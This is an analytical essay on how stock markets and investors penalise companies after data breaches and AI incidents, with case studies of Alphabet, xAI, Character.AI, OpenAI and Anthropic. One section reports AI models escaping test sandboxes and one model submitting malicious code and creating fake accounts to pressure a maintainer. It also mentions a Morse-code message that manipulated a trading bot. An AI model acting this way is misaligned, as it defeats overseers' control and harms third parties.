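| Repeat attack | 584 | −0.14% | No |
| More severe | 18 | −0.23% | No |
| Less severe | 758 | −0.30% | Yes |

News coverage may appear to increase shareholders' losses only because big outlets cover worse attacks. After allowing for other features, Acquisti and colleagues found no difference in losses for breaches that a major newspaper or wire service reported. Severe attacks appeared to cost shareholders more on the day itself (0.50% against 0.14%), but 18 cases are too few to establish this.

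The type of data matters more consistently. Maréchal and colleagues found that data breaches cost shareholders an average of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, while ransomware (software that locks a company's files until it pays) and nine other kinds of incident had no significant effect. The breach result came from an ordinary regression without the two corrections, and one of 11 categories could easily appear significant by chance. But it agrees with Kamiya and colleagues' finding on financial data, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The study's claim that health companies lose 5.2% is much weaker, because the estimate was not significant and turned positive under the other method.

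In the 2006 study, breaches that affected more than 500,000 people cost shareholders 2.7% on the day (though there were only nine of them), while breaches that affected fewer than 100,000 cost them nothing. The percentage loss shrank by about 0.8 points for every tenfold increase in a company's market value.

Researchers disagree about whether repeat attacks cost shareholders more than first attacks. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that first attacks cost the most, but Kamiya and colleagues found much larger losses when a second attack came within a year. Both can be true if investors expect large companies to face occasional attacks but penalise one that hasn't fixed its defences.

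Shareholders seem to lose more when the company is at fault, as they did with airlines. *Market Price Effects of Data Security Breaches* (Morse, Raval and Wingender, 2011) found heavier losses after breaches that reasonable precautions would have prevented, and those losses persisted for several years. In the 2006 study, companies lost nothing on average when they could attribute the failure to a contractor. Kamiya and colleagues found that the market reaction was about six percentage points worse for companies whose boards had shown no attention to risk.

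In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's data, companies with above-average privacy policies lost about 1.5 points more after an attack than other companies did. This fits Klein and Leffler's theory better than the idea that a good privacy record works like insurance.

The 2006 study offers slight evidence against the view that markets ignore harm to outsiders. Breaches of data about people with no direct relationship to the company cost shareholders 0.60% on the day, against 0.46% for breaches of customers' data. There were only 17 breaches of outsiders' data, and the difference was not significant. But investors did penalise companies for these breaches, perhaps because regulators and courts can act for the people concerned.

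### Attacks that companies withheld

All these studies leave out attacks that never became public. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, partly addressed this gap by comparing attacks that companies disclosed with those they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell about 0.7% after a disclosed attack and about 3.6% in the month when outsiders exposed a withheld one. They estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has occurred.

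Amir and colleagues conclude that managers withhold the more severe attacks, so the gap between the 0.7% loss after disclosure and the 3.6% loss after exposure does not show that disclosing an attack is better for shareholders. If a severe attack costs 3.6% whenever investors learn of it, hiding it is always cheaper, apart from any legal penalty, because investors may never find out. If the two groups of attacks were equally serious, hiding one would make sense for shareholders only if the chance of exposure were below about 19%.

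Hidden attacks also weaken the incentive to prevent them. If half of all breaches stay secret, a 1% penalty deters like a 0.5% one.

US rules have since made it riskier to hide a breach. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, has required listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (important to investors). In *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, Ostertág and Stanek collected 48 of these filings up to June 2025. Share prices fell by an average of 3.1% in the five days after the filing and were down 2.7% after 20 days.

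The losses are larger than in the news-based studies, as one would expect from incidents that the companies themselves decided were material. They also vary widely. The five-day loss is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, but the 20-day loss is only about one standard error from zero. One company's shares fell 62% on the eighth day for reasons not directly linked to its incident, and the researchers counted amended filings as separate events.

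### Whether the penalty changes behaviour

Kamiya and colleagues found that attacked companies gave their boards more oversight of risk and strengthened their information technology. The companies also cut the chief executive's bonus as a share of total pay, and replaced some share options, which reward big gains without punishing losses, with shares that the executive cannot sell for some years. Some managers lose their jobs, as Equifax's chief executive did after a breach exposed the data of 143 million people. When Target disclosed its breach, it announced security measures costing $100 million, about a ninth of that day's fall in its market value.

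This partly supports the view that markets make companies careful. The companies acted after the harm, and they may have been responding to regulators, lawsuits or embarrassment rather than their share price. Other companies may also learn from an attack, because a successful one lowered the share prices of the victim's competitors too. In terms of the race models, investors seem to see an attack more as a sign of shared danger than as a chance for rivals to win customers.

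Lenders may reward security. Maréchal and colleagues cite research by Jensen and Paine, which found that American municipalities' borrowing costs did not change in the first 30 days after a ransomware attack, then fell over the next two years as the municipalities spent more on technology.

Laws that require companies to notify victims have made more breaches public. In Acquisti and colleagues' sample, reported breaches rose from three in 2004 to 51 in 2005, which they attribute mainly to a California disclosure law rather than to an increase in breaches. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti later estimated that such laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%.

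Laws that require companies to disclose data breaches may raise the risk of later share-price crashes. Ostertág and Stanek cite a 2024 study that found this effect among 3,615 US companies between 1997 and 2019. Another 2024 study links the laws to managers hoarding bad news. If that is right, a company that must reveal its breaches may hide other problems until they all come out together.

### What a penalty of this size could pay for

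According to a model Gordon and Loeb published in 2002, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss from a breach on security, for the kinds of vulnerability they considered. A company facing the median loss of $123 million and a hypothetical 10% chance of a breach each year has an expected annual loss of $12.3 million, so it should spend at most about $4.5 million a year on prevention.

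The ceiling rises if the company has to count harm to others. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a report by Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, extends the model to such harm. If outsiders lose four times as much as the company, the ceiling for society is about $22.6 million. A company that counted only its own losses would leave as much as $18 million of worthwhile protection unbought.

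The same penalties can go into the earlier example of an AI developer that considers three more months of testing. The testing has to save at least $190 million in expected losses, and it cuts the chance of an incident by two percentage points. For a developer worth $1 trillion:

| Loss per incident | Private penalty | Expected saving from testing | Does the testing pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
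| 0.06% (large companies, prominent coverage) | $0.6 billion | $12 million | No |
| 0.30% (average of the 776 reports) | $3 billion | $60 million | No |
| 0.76% (average of Kamiya's attacks) | $7.6 billion | $152 million | No |
| 1.12% (personal financial data exposed) | $11.2 billion | $224 million | Yes |

The testing is worthwhile only if the largest average penalty applies, and the evidence on company size suggests that a $1 trillion developer would lose a smaller percentage of its market value than the averages imply.

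If the developer can do the same work without delaying the release, the cost falls to $50 million, and avoiding a penalty of 0.30% would cover it even with no extra revenue from customers. Penalties like those for data breaches can therefore justify spending on encryption, security staff and outside testers, but they rarely justify delaying a release. On Gan's estimate of what a month's delay costs a developer of this size, the largest saving in the table would cover about six hours of delay. If Gan's figure is ten times too high, the saving would cover two and a half days.

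## What AI incidents have cost their developers so far

Researchers can study hundreds of dated data breaches at listed companies but far fewer AI incidents, and most of the companies in the existing studies of AI incidents use AI rather than develop it. Only a handful of cases involve developers, and in most of those the company had no share price when the incident happened.

### Event studies of AI failures

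Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they lowered the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, as they do after data breaches. Recent failures cost more than older ones, perhaps because AI now runs a bigger part of each business or newspapers cover its failures more. Inaccurate AI cost shareholders most, followed by unsafe AI, breaches of privacy and unfair treatment. That order roughly fits the view that markets punish harm to customers, since customers notice a wrong answer more easily than a bias against somebody else. But unfair treatment can also hurt customers, such as loan applicants.

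*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger loss, with an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% across five American companies. That is about half the average loss after accounting fraud, and well above the loss when a drug maker permanently withdraws a drug.

Five companies are too few to support such a figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they lost 70%, 20%, 10%, 4% and 1.2%. The average loss is 21.04%, but it falls to 8.8% without the worst case. The standard error is about 12.7 points, so with only five observations the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 56% to a gain of 14%, and the average loss is not statistically significant. The banks with AI incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other banks, so some of them may already have been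 in trouble.

Durongkadej and colleagues also report that the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. If a bank index's unexplained movement is 0.7% a day, the average three-day loss over five events has a standard error of about 0.5%, so a loss of 0.13% is indistinguishable from zero.

One study that does include AI developers is *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023). It examined 31 fines of at least €450,000 that European data-protection authorities imposed between 2020 and 2022, including fines on Google, Meta and Amazon. The researchers measured abnormal returns from five trading days before each fine to five days after. Returns were significantly negative for only three of the fines, and the researchers concluded that markets don't punish the conduct that led to them. Meta's shares showed no detectable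 abnormal loss around any of its four fines, which totalled €912 million.

The conclusion is too strong. The 31 returns average −2.1%, with a t-statistic of about −1.7, so the data are consistent with an average anywhere from −4.7% to +0.5%. The median return is only −0.6%.

Two of the three significant losses are also doubtful. Google's 8.9% loss occurred around a €5 million fine dated 11 March 2020, the day the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. The study links Amazon's 13.4% loss to a €746 million fine that it dates to February 2022, but Luxembourg's regulator imposed that fine in July 2021. The February date belongs to a €2 million fine on an Amazon subsidiary in Spain, so the study matched the price movement with the wrong news. Many of the fines also had little to do with AI, such as those British Airways and Ticketmaster paid for ordinary data breaches.

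Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When AI ethics fail and trigger negative spillovers on customer firms*, use an event study to measure the damage that ethical failures in AI do to customer companies. In Tsoy's model, such losses make customers willing to pay a developer for safety.

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) tested instead whether investors demand a higher return from shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk, published between 2016 and 2025, by type of danger and measured how each share moved with news of each type. Four types gave usable measures, and only "misinformation" reliably predicted returns. Shares that moved most with it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those that moved least, after standard risk adjustments. The misinformation measure peaked mostly on policy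 news, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders, so investors seem to want compensation for uncertainty about regulation.

Shen could not get a usable measure of AI system failures, the category closest to an incident in the sense used here. An accident could still cost the company that has it. An investor who owns hundreds of companies can ignore the risk that any particular one has an accident, and demand no extra return for it, but still value that company less when an accident happens.

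### Google's two bad days

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had the two most famous share-price falls after an AI mistake. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, in an advertisement where the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value that day. Its shares fell again a year later, after Google's Gemini chatbot drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races and Google stopped it from drawing people.

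| | Bard error | Gemini images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day of the fall | 8 February 2023 | 26 February 2024 |
| Alphabet's shares | −7.7% | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite index | −1.7% | −0.1% |
| Rough abnormal return | −6.0% | −4.3% |
| Time to regain the earlier price | About two months | About three weeks |

The abnormal return is a rough estimate, based on the assumption that Alphabet's shares normally move in line with the Nasdaq. Both losses are many times the average for a data breach. The first, which followed the telescope mistake, matches the loss from a drug recall, although the mistake hurt nobody.

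Other news explains much of the first fall. The day before, Microsoft had shown a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology, and Microsoft's shares rose 4.2%. On the day of the fall, Google held an event in Paris that disappointed investors. Investors had reason to think Google might lose part of its search business, and the mistake suggested that it was behind. Alphabet's shares fell another 4.4% the next day.

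A few days later, a researcher showed that Microsoft's own demonstration of Bing had misreported companies' financial results, but Microsoft's shares barely moved. If investors had been punishing carelessness, both companies' shares should have fallen.

Google suspended the images of people on a Thursday, but the second fall in its shares came only on the following Monday, after a weekend of criticism of the company's management. The shares had recovered by 18 March, when a report that Apple might use Gemini in its iPhones sent them up again. A fall that reverses in three weeks costs a company little unless it needs to sell shares in the meantime.

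These cases are also a biased sample. People remember the Bard error because the shares fell, and nobody keeps a list of mistakes that weren't followed by a fall. An average over famous cases would therefore overstate the penalty.

### Grok and xAI's fundraising

xAI had no public share price until June 2026, so its fundraising is the best guide to what investors thought of its incidents. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X, the social network that belongs to the same company. xAI deleted the posts and apologised. Within a week the US Department of Defense gave it a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

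Around the start of 2026, X users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. On 6 January 2026, while the scandal was in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. The reported valuation was about $230 billion, roughly double the combined value xAI had given itself and X in March 2025.

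The round is limited evidence that investors didn't care, because they had probably agreed most of the terms before the images spread. The next valuation, $250 billion when SpaceX took over xAI in February, is even weaker evidence, because Elon Musk controlled both companies. xAI's valuation might also have risen more without the scandals, since valuations were rising across the industry. OpenAI's, for example, went from $300 billion to $500 billion between March and October 2025.

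The incidents continued until shortly before the SpaceX share sale. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists at least five from 2026 among the summer's additions to the AI Incident Database, a public register. In January, Grok reportedly generated images when X users asked it to "unredact" photographs of children and women from the Jeffrey Epstein files. In May, a user reportedly sent a message in Morse code that made a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. SpaceX still raised $75 billion in June. Its rocket and satellite businesses account for a good part of investors' demand, but the sale shows at least that Grok's record didn't prevent the company from raising money.

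Most of the people in those images had never paid xAI, so the episodes fit the view that harming people who aren't customers costs a developer little. Regulators can still make such harm costly, since a large fine or a ban on Grok would reduce the profits investors expect from xAI.

### Models that reached outside systems

In 2026, models from two developers escaped their test environments. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The institute reported in October that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

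OpenAI had several such episodes. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), a paper on how safety penalties can favour models that hide their misbehaviour, cites press reports from September. On the 5th, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had confirmed a "wiki incident" and was working on rules for disclosing more. On the 26th, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

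The pause is the clearest cost in either company's record, and no share price measures it. In Gan's model, a month's delay costs a developer 2.75% of its value. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI later sought, a week's delay would cost about $8 billion, twice the total private penalty in the invented example at the start. Even if Gan's figure is ten times too high, a week would cost about $800 million, more than most companies lose from a data breach. So when an incident stops training, the race between developers makes it expensive. But only a developer that chooses to stop bears this cost.

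OpenAI was also seeking new funding that month, and its target valuation was later cut. The escapes may have contributed to the cut, but so may the price it was asking, its losses, or the fall in AI-linked shares on 14 September.

Harm involving ChatGPT's users has had even less visible effect on OpenAI's finances. Eleven of the additions in Atherton's roundup concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice, and at least eight of those involve ChatGPT or one of the models behind it. They include allegations that the chatbot helped to plan a mass shooting at Florida State University and a school stabbing in Finland. The victims of those attacks were third parties, so lawsuits are their main way of making OpenAI pay, and courts will take years to decide how much.

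Anthropic also suffered a conventional intrusion. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet.

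A listed company of ordinary size would probably have lost a fraction of a percent of its market value. Anthropic's shares did not start trading until the following month, and they closed their first day above the offer price. Buyers already knew about the intrusion and the UK test, so the price included any discount they wanted, and nobody can measure that discount separately.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

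Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, is the only company in this record to fail after its incidents. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after a wave of claims that its app had contributed to mental illness and suicide among teenagers (CNN, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026).

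The lawsuits were one cause among several. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, names weak revenue beside the deaths. The news site 404 Media took detailed figures from the chief executive's statement to the court, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats them:

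| Item | $ million a month |
| --- | --- |
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Character.AI spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and salaries in 2026. Even at its peak revenue, it would have lost more than $4 million a month before legal costs. In 2024, computing alone cost more than twice that peak revenue. The company would therefore have needed new investors even if nobody had sued.

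The deaths could still have determined whether those investors came. 404 Media's Jason Koebler argues that other AI companies have similar costs, but survive because they keep raising cash or can draw on advertising profits. Investors have little reason to put money into a company that may have to hand it to claimants. Regulators were pushing Character.AI to check its users' ages, which threatened its revenue from the young people who liked it most. Many staff left because they doubted the company would last. A poor safety record is supposed to hurt a company in each of these ways, but the published figures don't show how much each one contributed.

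The penalty also did not affect some of the people who had profited. In August 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence to its technology, and much of that money went to the company's early investors. The first lawsuit over a teenager's death came two months later. Investors who expect to sell before the harm becomes public have little reason to pay to prevent it.

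The bankruptcy also shows how a company's value limits what victims can recover. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property. The total is about $52 million, a twentieth of the 2023 valuation, for more than 200 potential creditors and other parties. Several families had already settled with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, and Google's part in those settlements mattered because it can pay.

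### 14 September 2026

On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down, with independent monitoring of models during development and regulation at home and abroad. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. On Monday AI-linked shares fell around the world. The table combines closing prices from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) with figures from Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, who wrote while American markets were still open:

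| Company | What it sells or owns | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank | Large stake in OpenAI | 10% or 13%, depending on the report |
| Nokia | Network equipment | About 8%, in early trading |
| Infineon | Chips | More than 7%, in early trading |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | More than 6% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | 6% |
| Micron, Sandisk | Memory and storage | About 5% |
| AMD | AI chips | 4% |
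| Nvidia | AI chips | 3.3% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | 1.2% |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | Slight |
| Nasdaq index fund | Large technology companies | 0.5% |

One reading is that investors became afraid of the technology. The essay described the risks as serious, and it came after what Ruwitch and Martínez (2026), in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, describe as a string of security incidents involving AI agents. It also came after an Anthropic researcher, Jason Coxon, resigned and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. If the heads of the companies were worried, investors might have concluded that an expensive accident was more likely than they had thought.

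Investors may instead have feared lower sales, since a slower industry would buy fewer chips, less memory and less electrical equipment. CNBC, which Sunil cites, reported this as investors' concern on the day.

The losses fit the second reading better. Apart from SoftBank, the biggest losers sell equipment to the companies that build AI. Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which supply power equipment, also fell, and it is hard to see how a dangerous model would hurt them except by reducing orders. Amazon, which buys the equipment and would share the blame for an accident at a developer it has invested in, fell only slightly. An accident serious enough to alarm Amodei would also damage companies outside AI, yet the broad technology fund lost just 0.5%.

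Still, the readings overlap, because an investor might sell chip shares thinking that recent incidents make a slowdown more likely. SoftBank's fall fits both readings, since either an accident or slower growth would hurt OpenAI.

The fall was also less dramatic than the headlines suggest. If Nvidia usually moves 1.7 times as much as the fund, its expected return that day was about −0.85%, and its abnormal return about −2.5%. That is a little over one standard deviation if its unexplained movement is ordinarily 2% a day. If a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by a quarter, a 2.5% fall means investors raised their estimate of its probability by about ten percentage points. President Trump rejected the call the same day, which probably kept that estimate low.

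If fear of lower sales drove the fall, investors penalised the industry's suppliers for caution. The episode is weaker evidence of how investors treat developers. In Gan's model, a slowdown that binds every developer costs each of them about a tenth as much as slowing down alone would. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders had backed the slowdown, had no publicly traded shares.

### When one company's news moves the benchmark

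Days like this one are also hard to measure with an event study, which subtracts the return on a benchmark and so works only if the event didn't move the benchmark. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives two older examples of news about one company moving a rival's shares. When Intel admitted delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, AMD's shares rose because investors expected it to win Intel's customers. When US regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, Eli Lilly's shares rose because it was developing a similar one.

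Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident costs a developer 5% of its value. The developer makes up a fifth of an index of AI companies and normally moves in line with it:

| Effect on the rivals' shares | Return on the index | Measured abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.0% | −4.0% |
| They fall 2%, because investors see a shared danger | −2.6% | −2.4% |
| They rise 2%, because investors expect customers to switch | +0.6% | −5.6% |

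The true loss is 5% in every row. The measured loss is half that when an incident frightens investors about all AI, and more than 5% when it sends customers to rivals. Taking the developer out of the index removes only the error caused by its own share price moving the index. If rivals fell 2%, the measured loss would still be 3%.

AI news affects the shares of an unusually wide range of companies. In February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic released a tool for legal work, though none of the three develops leading models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares which usually rise with AI news did especially well around model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

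*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) shows that news can affect a control group too. In its exploratory study of news on 24 February 2026, trading roughly doubled in the software and service companies under threat, and it also doubled in the comparison companies.

Johannesson and colleagues suggest several remedies. Researchers can leave affected companies out of the industry index, use only a broad market index, estimate what the industry index would have done without the news, or look at prices minute by minute. None of these works in every case. The largest technology companies make up so much of the American market that news affecting them also moves a broad index. Minute-by-minute prices help when news breaks during trading, but Amodei published on a Saturday, and by Monday morning the price reflected everything that had happened since Friday.

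### A study that could settle it

Anthropic's listing makes a better test possible, though its shares will not have traded for 90 days until about April 2027, or for 250 until about November. Researchers could write down all their choices before looking at any returns, as Fernández Domingos and Han did with their main predictions. The plan should fix at least:

1. What counts as an incident, so that nobody can add cases because the shares fell or drop them because they didn't.
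2. The moment the news became public. Incident databases usually don't give it. Atherton's roundup lists events by the date they happened, and one record added this summer concerns Google's earthquake alerts in February 2023. Companies are little help, since they rarely report AI incidents themselves, as Allmendinger and colleagues found.
3. Who was harmed, with customers and outsiders in separate groups.
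4. The benchmark, with AI companies and their main suppliers left out, and a separate measure of what happened to rivals.
5. A separate group for announcements of caution, such as delays, pauses and calls to slow down.
6. The corrections for volatile days and for shares that move together, which Maréchal and colleagues showed can overturn a result.

Grouping announcements of caution separately would help with the dispute over 14 September. If AI shares fall when a developer pauses training but not when someone reveals a dangerous failure, investors care about lost sales. If shares fall after failures that lead to no pause, investors care about the danger, or at least about its cost to the company.

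The main obstacle to measuring these losses is their size relative to ordinary share-price movements. If a developer's unexplained share-price movement is 2% a day, or 2.8% over two days, a single incident has to lower the price by about 5.5% to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting an average loss of 1% would take about 60 incidents, and detecting a loss of 0.3%, which is typical of data breaches, would take about 700. The AI Incident Database added 148 records between May and July 2026, but most concern scams, fake videos or robotaxis, and few could plausibly move a listed developer's shares.

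Lawsuits may produce estimates sooner. Shareholders who sue over a fall in the share price normally need an event study to show what the news cost them, and AI-related cases made up more than 40% of the "current trend" securities class actions that Stanford Law School counted in 2025. Those estimates will come from experts paid by one side and will cover only incidents after which the shares fell.

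## Is a safety reputation worth more than being first?

AI incidents show what a failure costs a developer, but not what the developer earns by being careful (R) or loses by waiting (D) in the condition R + (q × P) > C + D. Anthropic is the best company for studying both, because its founders left OpenAI, built a brand on safety, and in October 2026 had to tell investors how that brand affects the business.

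Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, is better evidence than the company's marketing because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. The news site The State of AI points out that, until the filing, warning about dangerous AI had helped Anthropic commercially by setting it apart from its rivals.

### What Anthropic told investors

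Anthropic says in its prospectus that its emphasis on safety may attract business customers, and that a safety lapse could therefore hurt it more than it would hurt other developers. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts both effects. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes lists ways a failure could hurt shareholders, including lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers.

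The company also warns of the opposite risk, that its precautions may slow its models' progress relative to its rivals' and hold back revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports an example from the filing, in which Anthropic delayed a new model's pretraining, the long first stage when a model learns from a huge body of data, to better protect the finished model from theft.

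The most useful figure for estimating D is the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from new models. In the third quarter of 2026, models released in the previous six months earned more than 80% of its revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports total revenue of $16.956 billion, so new models earned about $13.6 billion in three months.

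That is not what a three-month delay would cost. Without the new models, many of the same customers would have gone on paying for older ones. The 80% figure shows that customers move quickly to Anthropic's latest model, which usually takes them little effort, but not how many would move to another company if the latest model came late. The possible losses cover a wide range:

| What customers do during a three-month delay | Revenue lost in the quarter |
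| --- | --- |
| Keep spending as planned, on older models | None |
| Take a tenth of their new-model spending to rivals | $1.4 billion |
| Spend no more than they did the quarter before | $5.4 billion |
| Leave, if they would have used a new model | $13.6 billion |

The third row is a reasonable guess for a company that grows by releasing better models. It assumes that a three-month delay pushes Anthropic's revenue growth back by one quarter, so that the company earns $11.6 billion in the third quarter, the same as in the second. In every later quarter it would earn what it should have earned the quarter before, and the losses would add up for as long as revenue grew. Anthropic has projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, or about $49 billion a quarter. By the time it reached that level, the delay would have cost it about $37 billion (49 − 11.6).

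The $37 billion of lost revenue is just under 3% of a market value of $1.3 trillion. Under Gan's model of the race, the loss would be about 8%, or $107 billion, because the model includes the chance that a rival gets ahead and wins the commercial prize. The $37 billion is revenue rather than profit, but Anthropic couldn't cut its costs much if it sold less. Rijo reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and it would owe that money whether or not a model came out on time.

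In the invented example at the start, a three-month delay cost $200 million. Anthropic would lose that much revenue if rivals took 1.5% of what its new models earn in a quarter.

### Customers after the Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on R, because the company publicly gave up a large customer for an easily understood reason while rivals were ready to take the work.

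The direct loss was small, since Anthropic's contract with the Department of Defense was worth at most $200 million. The government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk threatened much more, because it could stop military contractors from using Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the label could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, though the company was then arguing its case in court and had reason to stress the harm.

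The litigation is ongoing. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), the district court that sided with Anthropic in August ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Nolan adds that the court found the designation violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost in September.

Some consumers took Anthropic's side. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The next day, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, according to an estimate by the app-data firm Sensor Tower. Claude topped the free-download chart in Apple's US store. But a one-day jump in uninstalls doesn't show how many people stayed away, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

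Business spending rose steeply after the refusal. The table shows annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The figures up to May come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, the July figure from The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, and the October estimate from the research firm Sacra:

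| Date | Annualised revenue, $ billion | Approximate growth per month since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | 9 | |
| February 2026 (refusal) | 14 | 25% |
| March | 19 | 36% |
| April | 30 | 58% |
| May | 47 | 57% |
| July | 65 | 18% |
| October | 80 | 7% |

The refusal didn't stop customers from buying. If the dispute had cost Anthropic, say, $3 billion a year, the company's growth in May would have made up the loss in less than a week.

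It is harder to argue that the refusal caused the growth. Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention, which is a group of customers' current spending as a percentage of what they spent a year earlier, at about 900% at the end of September. Multiplying Anthropic's revenue of $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 by nine gives $12.4 billion, or 73% of its revenue a year later. This estimate is rough because companies define retention differently, but it suggests that most of that later revenue came from customers who had chosen Anthropic at least five months before the dispute.

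### Safety or better models

Those customers may have spent more because they trusted the company, but a simpler explanation is that its models had become much more useful, especially for programming. SiliconANGLE (2026) names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as one of the main causes of the growth. Within a year of its general release, Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

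Anthropic's results over the summer help to separate the two explanations. Its reputation for safety did not obviously change between the second and third quarters, but its position in the race did, and its growth slowed. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, when it also returned to an operating loss. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its competitors'. He also mentions customers' problems with data retention on Claude Fable, its top model, and the possibility that businesses use less AI in summer.

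OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Within about two weeks, it accounted for 13% of the business spending on AI that passes through Ramp, a corporate expense platform, compared with 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models, customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. That month, the press reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments. Customers as a group spent more with OpenAI even though these reports gave those who put safety first a new reason to avoid it.

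I wouldn't rely too heavily on two weeks of data. OpenRouter's users can switch models almost at will, unlike a hospital, and the Ramp comparison covers only one model from each company. Some investors told Reuters that Astra was no great threat because large companies take a long time to replace a supplier. Still, spending moved in the direction that model quality would predict, which was the opposite of what the safety news would predict.

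*Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a research note for the data company PitchBook, supports the investors' view. Rolfes estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, while switching costs last longer. He also puts Claude Code's share of business spending on AI coding at 54%. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, gives the same figure, so Rolfes's may not be independent.

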